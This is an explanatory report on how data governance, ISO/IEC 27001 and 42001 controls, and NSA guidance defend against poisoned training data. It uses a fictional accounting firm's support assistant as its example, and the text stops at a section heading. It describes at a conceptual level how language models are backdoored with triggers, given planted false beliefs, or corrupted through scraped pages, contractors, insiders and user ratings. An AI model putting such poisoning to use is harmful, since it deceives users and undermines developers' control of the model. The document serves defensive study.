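# Data governance and information security management as defences against corrupted training data

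## Training data, its corruption, and the systems meant to protect it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind a chatbot, first learns from a huge body of general text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the work it will do. Anyone who can change the examples at either stage can change the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, starts from the premise that an attacker who can manipulate a model's data can manipulate the decision logic it learns from that data.

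Organisations have two ways of looking after data that predate chatbots. Data governance consists of the rules, roles and records that determine where data comes from, who may change it and what quality it must have. An information security management system (ISMS) is a documented cycle in which an organisation assesses its security risks, chooses measures against them, checks the measures and corrects faults. How well these protect a model depends heavily on where the bad data gets in.

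Suppose a firm that sells accounting software wants an assistant to answer customers' support questions. It starts with an LLM that another company trained and fine-tunes it on its own archive of support tickets, a question-and-answer dataset from a public hub (a website where people share datasets and models), and pages scraped (copied automatically by a program) from forums and help sites. Once the assistant is running, customers rate its answers, and the firm retrains it on the ratings.

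### Who can change the data at each step

Outsiders have the most influence over training data when it is being collected. Developers of large models need so much text that they scrape it from wherever they can find it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, which can pick up text that anyone puts on the web, from later stages, where an attacker needs some access to the pipeline that ordinary web users lack. This distinction is roughly right for the big developers but not for the accounting firm, which puts scraped pages straight into its fine-tuning set.

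To reach the training data, a hostile web page must be collected in the crawl (the automated sweep that copies pages), its text must survive extraction, and it must pass the quality filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) treats survival through these steps as something to measure, since the filters may remove the page before any model is trained on it.

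Next the firm's engineers clean the data. They remove duplicates, strip out menus and adverts, and put everything in one format. A dishonest engineer could corrupt the data at this stage, but a more ordinary problem is that cleaning can hide earlier tampering. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that normalisation and deduplication can remove the surface irregularities that would have revealed it.

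People then label the data by sorting tickets into categories, writing model answers or picking the better of two replies. Firms often hire outside contractors for this, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) identifies infiltration of those contractors as a way to corrupt the data. An outsider may not need to control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware classifiers that learn from files anybody can submit, where the attacker chooses only the file and anti-virus software supplies the label.

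Between collection and training, the data sits in storage, perhaps for months. Administrators can alter it there, as can employees with write access, a cloud supplier, or an intruder who has stolen a password from any of them. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) lists malicious insiders who put poisoned samples straight into the training pipeline. During the training run, the people who maintain the training code can alter the data too, including outsiders who maintain the open-source libraries it uses. Someone with access at this stage can also change the model's parameters directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

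Retraining a model on user feedback again gives outsiders a way to corrupt it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user with only prompts and upvote or downvote buttons could plant false facts in a model for all its users and push it towards insecure code. This is awkward for a security team because the user breaks no rule and enters no forbidden area. The NSA advises handling feedback to the same security standard as training data, which is sensible, but protecting ratings from alteration doesn't help if the customer's rating was dishonest to begin with. The danger is also not new, since Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself in real time from Twitter conversations in 2016, and the company took it down within a day.

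### Two routes in

These openings are of two kinds. In corruption at source, the data was already bad when the developer collected it. In tampering inside the pipeline, an intruder, an insider or a supplier with access altered the data afterwards. According to the NSA, anyone who uses third-party data must guard against both, by making sure that the data is sound when it arrives and that nobody can compromise it later.

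Most security controls (specific measures that reduce a risk, such as access restrictions or change approvals) address only tampering. For example, a cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file and that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The firm computes the hash of the hub dataset on the day it arrives and again just before training. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the file in between, but they will also match if the file was already poisoned when it arrived. Access restrictions and change logs have the same limitation, because they protect the version the firm accepted even if that version contained poison.

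IEEE's *Data Governance* separates data quality, which includes accuracy and completeness, from data integrity, which means that nobody has altered the data without authority since its creation. A forum post about accounting that its author wrote to mislead a model has perfect integrity, because the author had every right to post it and nobody has changed it since. But the post is inaccurate, and a checker has to know something about accounting to notice that.

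Some cases are hard to classify. Outsiders write much of the content in support tickets and customer ratings, so this data can be corrupt at source even though the firm stores it in its own database. A labelling contractor can tamper with the firm's existing data by dishonestly relabelling its tickets, or supply data that is already corrupt by writing dishonest new examples.

### What a poisoner wants

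Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Whether ordinary testing will reveal the attack depends largely on the attacker's aim.

The crudest attacks aim to degrade the model's overall performance. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam messages full of words that appear in legitimate email, and a spam filter that learned from those messages began to block genuine mail. According to Vassilev and colleagues, monitoring standard performance metrics usually reveals these attacks because accuracy drops sharply.

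A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, the accounting assistant might answer everybody correctly, but approve any refund when a message contains one odd string of characters. The attacker in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* wants a high success rate with the trigger, and unchanged behaviour and capabilities without it. Typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the testers would have to find the trigger by luck.

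A planted false belief needs no trigger and affects every user who asks about the subject. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested this with factual comparisons and product comparisons, and the poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's choice in both. The accounting assistant might tell all customers that a rival's payroll tool is more reliable than the firm's own. Companies have a motive to plant such beliefs, since they can make money when chatbots recommend their products. A planted belief is harder to detect than general degradation, because only a tester who asks about payroll tools will see the answer, and it may pass for an honest opinion.

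Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning slightly differently, into availability poisoning (general degradation), backdoor poisoning, and targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs. A false belief comes closest to targeted poisoning. Their taxonomy dates from March 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, which focuses on attacks against AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

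### Accidents and drift

Plenty of bad data is accidental. For example, an export may lose half its rows, or a scraper may save the same page forty times. The NSA discusses duplicates and missing metadata alongside poisoning because they can also skew a model. Poisoning is deliberate and error is not, but many controls work without any knowledge of intent. A hash comparison, for instance, reveals a changed file whether someone changed it deliberately or by mistake.

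Drift is a separate problem in which the inputs a model receives in use move away from its training data, which may have been sound. For instance, customers may now ask about a tax rule that did not exist when the firm collected its tickets. NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling drift from attack: gradual change suggests drift, and abrupt, dramatic change suggests that someone is trying to compromise the model. This rule seems weak. One of the agency's own examples of a cause of drift is an upstream switch from miles to kilometres, which would produce an abrupt change. The rule also misses backdoors, which produce no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

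### Data governance and security management in practice

"Data governance" is a broad term, which the OECD applies to "diverse arrangements". Inside a company it usually means something more concrete. IEEE describes the typical parts as validation rules where data enters, automatic monitoring that flags anomalies, and a procedure that sends each error to a steward, the person responsible for that data. The accounting firm might make its head of support the steward of the ticket archive and require every ticket to carry a date, a product version and a resolution. It might also keep provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and what anyone did to it. Such rules would stop a broken export, but they would let through a well-formed ticket with a false answer unless someone competent read it. The provenance records would at least help the firm find and remove that ticket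 later.

Organisations usually build an ISMS to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. According to the final draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an ISMS is meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. On its website, ISO explains each with an example of how it can fail. Confidentiality means that only the right people can access information, and it fails when criminals obtain clients' login details and sell them. Integrity means that data is stored reliably and not erased or damaged, and it fails when a staff member accidentally deletes a row in a file. Availability fails when a database goes offline and the backup is inadequate. Integrity matters most for poisoning, but ISO's explanation of it covers the safekeeping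 of data, not whether the data was true to begin with.

The cycle begins when the organisation decides which of its activities the ISMS covers. Risk assessment comes next. The accounting firm might record the risk that somebody edits the ticket archive before a training run. It names a risk owner, judges how bad the consequences would be and how likely the event realistically is, and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. If the risk is too high, the firm picks controls. For example, it might allow only two engineers to write to the archive and require a second person to approve each change. The firm checks its choices against the standard's reference list for anything it has overlooked, and records which listed controls it has left out and why. The risk owner then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

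In an internal audit, an employee or an outside auditor hired by the firm checks whether these controls are being followed. For example, the auditor asks for the list of accounts that can write to the archive. If the list has three accounts and the plan allows two, the firm has to remove the extra one and find out how it got there. Management also reviews the whole system periodically.

The firm uses its own judgement to set the scope, estimate the likelihoods and decide how much risk to accept. A firm that never thinks of poisoned forum posts can follow every step of the cycle correctly and still have no control against them. However, the standard requires an organisation to consider its dependencies on other organisations when it sets the scope, which should lead the firm to consider the dataset hub.

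Some firms then invite an outside auditor to assess their management system for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, which is optional. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO, and an accreditation body may vouch for a certifier's competence. If the accounting firm is certified, an auditor found its cycle in working order but did not necessarily check the tickets for false answers. ISO/IEC describe the standard as a basis for assessing an organisation's ability to meet "the organization's own information security requirements", which may or may not include clean training data. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies the same kind of cycle to the development and use of AI.

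### What the accounting firm controls

| Data | Who writes it | What the firm controls before the data arrives | What it controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Customers and support staff | Who can open a ticket, and how staff answer | Storage, access and every later change |
| Hub dataset | The publisher and any contributors | Which dataset and which version to use | Its own copy |
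| Scraped pages | Anyone who can post on the sites | Which sites to scrape, and when | Its own copy, and what the filters remove |
| Customer ratings | Any customer | Who may rate, and how much one rating counts | Stored ratings |

The right-hand column barely changes from row to row because, once the data is on its own systems, the firm can restrict access to it, log changes and compare hashes. An ISMS is good at organising this work. The firm's control over the data before it arrives varies much more. With tickets, it can trace a suspicious entry to a customer account or an employee. With the hub dataset, it can confirm that it received the file the publisher released, but it must largely trust the publisher's care and honesty. Scraped pages are the hardest case. NSA notes that web-crawled data has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original curated version to compare a page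 with.

The firm also depends on data it never handles, namely whatever the other company used to train the base model. Bad material in that data can carry over into every model built on the base model, and the firm's storage controls cannot protect the original data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A standard or law sets requirements, but its text does not show whether firms meet them or whether meeting them keeps poisoned data out of training sets. A mathematical guarantee is firmer, but it holds only if its assumptions do, for example that an attacker has corrupted no more than a certain number of samples.

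Experiments show which attacks are possible, but they often assume that the attacker already has some access to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for example, the attacker can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will. How easily a real outsider could get those examples into the data is a separate question. Measurements of real data supplies help answer it by showing how much of a dataset strangers could change. Evidence of actual attacks has to come from incident records, which miss any backdoor that nobody has triggered.

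Hershkovitz writes that attacks on the training stages of deployed LLMs remain "largely theoretical", and also that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". These statements can both be true because the first is only about what has happened to deployed LLMs. The second draws on a wider set of cases, including Tay, which was a live product, and a 2018 study in which poisoned data misled a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

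## What ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 require for training data

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require an organisation to run a process for finding and treating its risks. Neither contains a rule against training a model on poisoned data, so the protection that training data gets depends on what the organisation includes in that process.

The current edition of 27001 dates from October 2022. Certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to it, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, so the control numbers in older guides are out of date. *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, a page on the commentary site ISO27001security, mentions one amendment since then, on climate change. In December 2025 the Japanese institute JIPDEC (2025) listed neither 27001 nor ISO/IEC 27002, a companion standard that explains the controls in detail, as under revision, though ISO27001security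 reports early work on an update of 27002. The definitions are less settled because 27001 takes its terms from ISO/IEC 27000, which ISO/IEC (2026) rewrote in July as an overview of the whole family and no longer treat as a terminology document.

### The cycle, clause by clause

A firm that claims conformity to ISO 27001 must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, but it can leave out any of the 93 controls in Annex A if it gives a reason.

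If the accounting firm is already certified when it decides to build its assistant, it should do a new risk assessment before the first training run rather than wait for the next scheduled review. Clause 8.2 requires one when someone proposes a significant change, and training a model on customers' tickets would surely count as a significant change.

Setting up an ISMS starts with defining its scope (clause 4.3). In practice, an inventory of assets comes next, because a firm can't assess the risk to a dataset it hasn't listed. The inventory is control 5.9 in Annex A rather than part of the compulsory clauses. The control asks for a list of information and associated assets with their owners, and does not mention training data. *Development-time threats*, part of the AI Exchange, a guide to AI security from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, points out that 27001 does not explicitly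 cover the security of development environments, and that an ISMS will protect them only if the firm takes the relevant assets and threats into account. OWASP therefore advises adding training, validation and test data to the inventory, along with model parameters and technical documentation. The accounting firm would need separate entries for the ticket archive, the hub dataset, the crawl, the customer ratings and, easiest to forget, every export that an engineer has taken from the archive.

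In the risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), the firm looks for ways that information in scope could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. Repeated assessments must produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". If one engineer rates the risk of an edited archive as high in March and another rates it as low in September, the firm should be able to explain what changed.

This definition of risk fits tampering better than corruption at source, because a forum post that was false from the start has not lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. A firm that still wants to record false source data as a risk has some support from ISO 42001, whose definition of information security includes a note that authenticity and reliability "can also be involved".

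Under clause 6.1.3, the firm can also choose controls that are not in Annex A. For instance, it could require an accountant to read a sample of the scraped answers before each training run.

The firm records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which must contain the controls it considers necessary, its reasons for including them, whether it has implemented each one, and its reasons for excluding any control in Annex A. One line might read "8.13, backup: necessary, because we may have to restore an altered ticket archive; implemented". Another might exclude control 8.30, on outsourced development, because the firm writes all its own software. Some companies publish their statements. Salesforce's *ISO Statement of Applicability (EN)* (2026), last updated on 18 November, covers the controls the company has adopted and any it has intentionally excluded.

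The firm has to choose internal auditors who can be impartial. When they find a fault, clause 10.2 requires the firm to look for the cause and for similar faults elsewhere. If they find an extra account on the ticket archive, for example, the firm should also check who can write to the hub dataset and the crawl.

Certification auditors look mainly at documents. According to ISO27001security, they check that the compulsory documentation exists and is fit for purpose, and may also check the paperwork for a sample of the controls the firm chose. They might therefore never look at the access list for the archive.

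### A valid certificate with the training data left out

The accounting firm might define its scope as the hosting and support of its accounting software. That scope includes the support database, which holds the ticket archive, but not the machine-learning team's storage. Every month the team exports the tickets to that storage, cleans them and trains the assistant on them. Clause 6.1.2 limits the risk assessment to information within the scope, so nobody has to assess the risk to the export. The certification auditor finds the support database's controls in order and recommends a certificate, but an employee could still rewrite answers in the export without touching anything the certificate covers.

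All of this would be within the rules. ISO27001security notes that organisations can set the scope as broadly or narrowly as they wish, and that a certificate for one department gives no assurance about the others. The duty to consider dependencies might lead someone to raise the export, but the firm would not have to do more than consider it.

Even when the data is inside the scope, management can accept a risk instead of reducing it. ISO27001security gives the example of a company that accepts the risk of malware and installs no antivirus software. Auditors may well challenge the decision, but if the analysis behind it is sound, the decision is not by itself a reason to refuse the certificate. The site explains that a certificate means a company has a conformant ISMS, not that it secures information. By the same logic, the accounting firm could judge that hostile forum posts are unlikely,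 have the risk owner sign for the remaining risk, and train on the crawl as it stands.

A customer who wants to know whether the certificate covers the assistant's training data therefore has to read the scope and the Statement of Applicability. It also helps to check the statement's date, because the certificate is unaffected if the firm later changes the statement, according to ISO27001security's summary of an unofficial note for certification auditors.

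### Annex A against insiders and intruders

About a dozen controls in Annex A of ISO 27001 protect data against tampering, but none is specifically for data integrity. ISO/IEC wrote them for information in general, and they stop different kinds of tampering.

Classification (5.12) determines how much protection a dataset gets. ISO/IEC (2022) tell organisations to classify information by its need for integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. People tend to consider only confidentiality, which would put scraped forum pages last because they are public. If the accounting firm also considers integrity, the crawl will rank high, and nobody will leave it in a shared folder where anyone with a staff account can rewrite it. The next control, "Labelling of information" (5.13), covers marking information with its class, not labelling training examples.

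Control 5.18 requires the firm to review access rights and remove them in line with its policy. This stops a labelling contractor whose job ended in March from changing labels in June. Control 8.2 restricts privileged accounts, such as those of administrators, who can often alter a file without using the application that would record the change. Secure authentication (8.5) makes a stolen password less useful. But none of these controls stops someone who needs write access for their work from corrupting the data.

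Segregation of duties (5.3) prevents the engineer who edits the archive from also approving the edit, so a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. The careless reviewer is probably the bigger problem. A reviewer can read through a change to forty tickets, but if a change reformats two hundred thousand tickets and rewrites the answers in forty of them, the reviewer will probably notice only the reformatting.

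The change management control (8.32) covers changes to "information processing facilities and information systems". That includes a server or a training script, but it is doubtful whether it includes the rows of a dataset, so a firm could pass an audit with strict approvals for changes to its software and none for changes to its data. Control 5.33 has the most apt wording in the annex because it calls for protecting records against falsification, and OWASP lists it among the useful standards for protecting stored development data. A training set is not obviously a "record", though, so the firm has to decide to treat it as one.

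Control 8.31 requires separate environments for development, testing and production. OWASP considers this only partly sufficient for AI. Ordinary software developers work with made-up data while the real data stays in production, but machine learning developers need the real data. Separating development from production therefore doesn't keep the training set away from the people who might tamper with it. OWASP proposes dividing the development environment as well, with separate areas for outside data, data engineering, model training and application development. An application engineer could then read the training data to investigate a bug but not change it.

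These divisions also limit what malicious software can do. OWASP warns that third-party software components running in the development environment, such as data-processing libraries, can access the training data and poison it. If the finished dataset is in a separate training area, a malicious library in the data engineers' area can't reach it, though it could still have altered the data before the transfer. Control 8.4, which covers write access to source code and software libraries, makes it harder for an employee to secretly change the training script.

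Logging (8.15) and monitoring (8.16) can reveal an edit to the data before the next training run, though they do not prevent it. For example, OWASP suggests watching for suspicious changes to data outside office hours. ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to protect their logs as well as keep them. This matters because an administrator who can alter the data may be able to alter the log too.

The firm can restore the original tickets from a backup (8.13), but only while a clean copy exists. If the firm keeps its backups for ninety days and an intruder changed the archive in January, every remaining copy will contain the change by June. If the dataset was already poisoned when it arrived, its backups will be poisoned too.

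### Suppliers and strangers

Controls 5.19 to 5.22 cover suppliers, and 5.23 covers cloud services. The supplier controls suit a labelling contractor well because the accounting firm can write conditions into the contract. It can require the contractor to vet its labellers, let the firm inspect their work, and ask before subcontracting the job. These conditions make it harder for an attacker to infiltrate the contractor's staff. The firm can also ask its cloud provider to show which of the provider's employees can access the stored data.

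The supplier controls fit the hub dataset poorly. Under control 5.20, the firm should agree security requirements with each supplier, but a volunteer who uploads a dataset for anyone to use has agreed to nothing and may be anonymous. Control 5.21 covers the supply chain for "ICT products and services", which might include a free dataset, but the firm's only leverage over the publisher is to refuse the dataset. The firm can still set rules for itself, such as taking datasets only from publishers it can identify and keeping a list of what it took. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable format for such a list.

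People who post on forums are not suppliers. The closest control that covers them is web filtering (8.23), under which an organisation manages access to external websites "to reduce exposure to malicious content". A typical filter blocks sites known for malware or fraud, which would not include an accounting forum with ten thousand honest posts and three dishonest ones. Threat intelligence (5.7) could help if somebody had noticed the dishonest posts and published a warning.

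### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, deals directly with AI and applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. India adopted an identical text in July 2024 (Bureau of Indian Standards, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023*, 2024). According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, the standard became a European standard unchanged in March 2026, and European national standards bodies had until September to adopt it.

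ISO 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 27001, so a firm can run both as one system. As under ISO 27001, the firm must produce a Statement of Applicability but need not adopt every control in the annex. The rules on scope are slightly looser, because ISO 42001 omits the duty to consider dependencies on other organisations (ISO/IEC, 2023). This is strange, given how many firms build on other people's models and data. The introduction does list managing suppliers and third parties as an example of a crucial process, so a careful firm would probably consider these dependencies anyway.

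ISO 42001's controls for data are A.7.2 to A.7.6. *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), an article by the audit firm Schellman published by the Cloud Security Alliance, gives their wording.

Under A.7.2, on data for development, the organisation must "define, document and implement data management processes" for developing AI systems. The accounting firm might write down that tickets go from the archive to a cleaning area and then to a training area, and who may move them. If the AI management system covers the machine-learning team, this would make someone responsible for the export, which was nobody's responsibility in the earlier example.

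Security comes up in the Annex B guidance on this control, but OWASP observes that the guidance only "briefly mentions" the risks to data during development. The British consultancy AvISO's list of topics for the control supports this. Security and safety threats from data-dependent development are one item, alongside privacy, transparency, the accuracy and integrity of the data, and how well the data represents the situations in which people will use the system. Firms need other sources to learn which threats exist and what to do about them.

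A.7.3 requires the organisation to determine and document details of how it acquires and selects data. A firm that scrapes web pages must therefore record which sites it uses and why. Schellman suggests that the record include the source of the data, the characteristics of that source and the data's prior handling. If the firm notes that a forum it scrapes lets anyone post without an account, it may decide to drop that forum. This is one of the few points in either standard at which a firm might stop bad data before it arrives.

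A.7.4, on quality, is the most demanding of the five data controls. The organisation must define its requirements for data quality and ensure that the data meets them, whereas the other four controls mostly require processes and documents. Schellman's questions for A.7.4 include whether the firm carries out "data poisoning checks", the most direct reference to corrupted data in its summary. But these checks are an example of what a firm could do, and the control obliges it to meet only its own requirements. ISO 42001's definition of data quality is just as open, since the data need only meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". A firm that requires only that tickets be complete can therefore count a false ticket as good data.

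A.7.5 requires a process for recording provenance throughout the life of the data and the system. According to AvISO, the record can include who created, updated and validated the data and when control of it changed hands, and organisations should consider whether they need measures to verify the record. Verification is therefore optional, and an unverified record for the hub dataset may contain only what the publisher chose to write on the download page. The record is still useful, because if the publisher later turns out to be dishonest, the firm can find every model that it trained on the dataset.

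A.7.6 requires documented criteria for choosing the methods used to clean and transform data. This makes it harder to disguise tampering as routine work, because an auditor can compare what an engineer did with what the document prescribes. Cleaning can also erase signs of earlier tampering, and the control helps with this only if the firm keeps the raw data, which A.7.6 does not require.

In AvISO's wording, supplier control A.10.3 calls for a process to ensure that the organisation's use of "services, products or materials provided by suppliers" fits its approach to responsible AI. "Materials" describes datasets better than any term in the supplier controls of 27001. The duty also covers the firm's own use of the material, so it can apply even without a contract. That makes it more useful for the hub dataset, although the firm again decides what counts as responsible.

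Customer ratings can be training data for systems that keep learning in use, which the introduction to ISO 42001 says "require special consideration". OWASP is more specific and recommends version control, restricted access and integrity checks for feedback data, but none of these deals with dishonest ratings.

### Newer standards on data quality and AI security

The definition of data quality in ISO 42001 comes from ISO/IEC 5259, a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, part 4 covers the process, and part 5 provides a governance framework. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025), this framework helps an organisation's governing body direct and oversee the work throughout the life of the data. The accounting firm can use the series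 to structure the quality requirements that A.7.4 does not specify. But the series defines quality by the organisation's own requirements, so the firm still has to decide that answers must be true and how it will check them.

ISO/IEC 27090 is the first standard in the 27000 family about attacks on AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, gives the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026, so few firms can have put it into practice yet. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, with about a page on how each attack works, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life. This fills much of the gap that OWASP found in 42001, because a firm doing a risk assessment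 now has an ISO/IEC document that names poisoning.

Unlike 27001, however, it gives advice rather than requirements, so a firm can ignore it and keep its certificate. ISO27001security also criticises it for largely leaving out accidents and insiders. The older controls in 27001 remain the better source for protecting the ticket archive from an insider who edits it.

### Three data sources against the controls

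The table pairs each source with the attack that suits it best. "Effective" means the control, if the firm applies it to training data, will normally stop the act or reveal it before training. "Partial" means it stops some cases or helps the firm trace and repair the damage. The ratings are judgements based on the wording of the controls, not measurements.

| Control | Support tickets: an employee or intruder edits the archive | Hub dataset: the publisher put poison in before the download | Scraped pages: a stranger posts false answers before the crawl |
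|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and classification (27001: 5.9, 5.12) | Partial: shows what needs protection | Partial: shows which copies to withdraw | Partial: shows which copies to withdraw |
| Access rights and separate environments (27001: 5.18, 8.2, 8.31) | Effective, except against people who need write access | No effect | No effect |
| Segregation of duties and change approval (27001: 5.3, 8.32) | Effective, if the reviewer reads the change | Partial: a reviewer can reject an unknown publisher | No effect: too many pages to approve one by one |
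| Logging and monitoring (27001: 8.15, 8.16) | Effective, if someone reads the logs before training | No effect | No effect |
| Backup (27001: 8.13) | Partial: restores the tickets while a clean copy exists | No effect | No effect |
| Supplier controls (27001: 5.19 to 5.23; 42001: A.10.3) | Partial: covers contractors and cloud staff | Partial: strong with a contract, weak with a volunteer | No effect |
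| Development and preparation processes (42001: A.7.2, A.7.6) | Partial: makes unplanned changes stand out | Partial: filters may remove some poison | Partial: filters may remove some poison |
| Acquisition and provenance (42001: A.7.3, A.7.5) | Partial: helps to trace altered tickets | Partial: can exclude a dubious publisher | Partial: can exclude a dubious site |
| Quality requirements (42001: A.7.4) | Partial: depends on what the firm checks | Partial: depends on what the firm checks | Partial: depends on what the firm checks |

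Only ISO 27001 controls are rated effective, and only in the first column. The ISO 42001 controls apply more widely, with some bearing on every source, but they are weaker wherever they apply. The rating for quality requirements (A.7.4) is the least certain because it depends on how the data is checked. A.7.4 could be the most useful control in the third column if an accountant reads a large sample of scraped answers, but it would be useless against poisoned data if a script only looks for empty fields.

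The first column would also show weaker protection if the attacker were a customer who writes misleading tickets. Such a customer needs no access to the archive, so most of the ISO 27001 controls would do as little against them as against the stranger on the forum.

### A process without a threshold

One argument for management systems is accountability. If a firm's AI assistant starts giving wrong tax advice, the firm can look up who owned the dataset, who could write to it and who accepted the remaining risk. These questions would be harder to answer in a firm where engineers look after the data informally, even if they do it well.

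The accounting firm will retrain its assistant many times, and a thorough check before the first run does not protect the tenth. The standards require risk assessments and audits at planned intervals, and a search for the cause whenever something fails. Management systems also deal with people, which technical defences mostly do not. Scanning a dataset for odd examples cannot reveal that the engineer who prepared it has just resigned in anger. Annex A of 27001 includes background checks (6.1), a disciplinary process (6.4) and duties that continue after someone leaves (6.5).

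Critics can object that the standards require a process but set no threshold for clean data. Two firms could hold the same ISO 42001 certificate even though one has an accountant check five hundred random answers before each run, and stops if more than two are wrong, while the other checks only that no field is empty. Both would have defined requirements and met them. ISO/IEC concede, in a note to the definition of a control in 42001, that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

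Defenders of the standards can reply that this flexibility is deliberate. ISO/IEC wrote ISO 27001 for organisations of every type and size, and says that ISO 42001 avoids specific guidance on management processes. ISO27001security considers the flexibility an advantage over more prescriptive schemes such as PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, because firms can adapt as threats change. An error rate that would be harmless in a film recommender could kill someone in a model that sets drug doses, so one limit for both would make little sense. A limit on poisoned data would also be hard to enforce, because an auditor could verify it only by finding the poisoned examples. An auditor could easily verify a limit on errors in a random sample, but a handful of backdoor examples would usually pass that check.

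This seems to defend the standards well but the certificate poorly, because ISO/IEC could let each firm set the number and still require the firm to publish it. At present, a firm that adopts control A.7.4 must have written requirements, and an auditor can ask to see the results of its checks, but customers see only the certificate unless they ask for more. A customer of the accounting firm who cares about the assistant's answers would learn more from the firm's written requirements for data quality than from either certificate.

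## What government guidance and law require

Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, most government documents on AI security name data poisoning as a threat, but most of them are only advice. The EU has a binding law, but its rules on training data will not apply until December 2027. China's rules are already in force and set a numerical pass mark for training data, which the ISO standards do not.

### Ten practices for data security

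*AI Data Security*, the guidance sheet that the NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025, recommends ten practices. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Some practices keep data correct and others only keep it secret, a difference that matters to a firm that is worried about poisoning and has a limited budget. The ratings in the last column are this report's judgements, not the agencies'.

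| Practice | What it mainly protects | Value against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance records | Integrity | High: can exclude a bad source, and helps to trace bad data later |
| Hashes and checksums | Integrity | High against tampering, none against corruption at source |
| Digital signatures on data and revisions | Integrity | High against tampering, none against corruption at source |
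| Trusted computing infrastructure | Both | Some: makes it harder to alter data during processing |
| Classification and access controls | Both | Some: limits who can write to the data |
| Encryption | Secrecy | Low: anyone who holds the key can still alter the data |
| Certified storage devices | Secrecy | Low: the certificate concerns the encryption |
| Privacy-preserving techniques | Secrecy | Mostly low |
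| Secure deletion | Secrecy | None |
| Regular risk assessments | Both | Depends on which risks the firm considers |

The integrity practices work best together. NSA recommends a signed, append-only database, in which people can add entries but never overwrite them, and whoever changes the data signs the change. If an engineer at the accounting firm corrects forty tickets, the database keeps the old entries and adds forty new ones with her signature. The firm verifies the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the firm should abort the run and audit the whole database. ISO 27001 contains nothing this specific. These practices would detect an intruder who edits the tickets directly, but not an engineer who signs forty dishonest corrections, although the signatures would show who made them.

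Privacy-preserving techniques can make poisoning harder to find. In federated learning, for example, a model learns from data that stays on many separate machines, so nobody can inspect the whole training set. Differential privacy is a partial exception, because it adds noise that limits how much any single record, including a poisoned one, can affect the result.

In addition to the ten practices, the agencies advise firms to filter training data for anomalies before every run that changes the model, including fine-tuning. They also suggest diluting poisoned data with clean data, and give separate advice for curated web datasets, snapshots and crawls.

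### Certificates from suppliers

The NSA advises buyers to "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" from their dataset and model suppliers. The supplier would attest that its systems are free from known compromised data.

The word "known" weakens the certificate. A publisher who has never looked for poison can honestly sign it, while one who checks and finds suspicious records has to investigate them first. The certificate could therefore give suppliers a reason not to look. NSA asks more of the curators of web datasets, who should certify that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. But they only have to do this "to the best of their ability", and no curator could honestly promise more for a billion web pages.

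A certificate can still be useful in a contract. If the accounting firm's labelling contractor signs a false one, the firm may have a claim against the contractor, and that risk gives the contractor a reason to check its staff's work. The volunteer who published the hub dataset has no such reason and will probably not sign anything. The agencies also do not specify what tests should support a certificate or who should verify it.

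A better request elsewhere in the sheet is that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. Suppose a publisher planted a thousand false answers in its own data and its filter caught 830. The accounting firm would learn more from that result than from a signed statement that the data is clean.

### Slow poisoning that looks like drift

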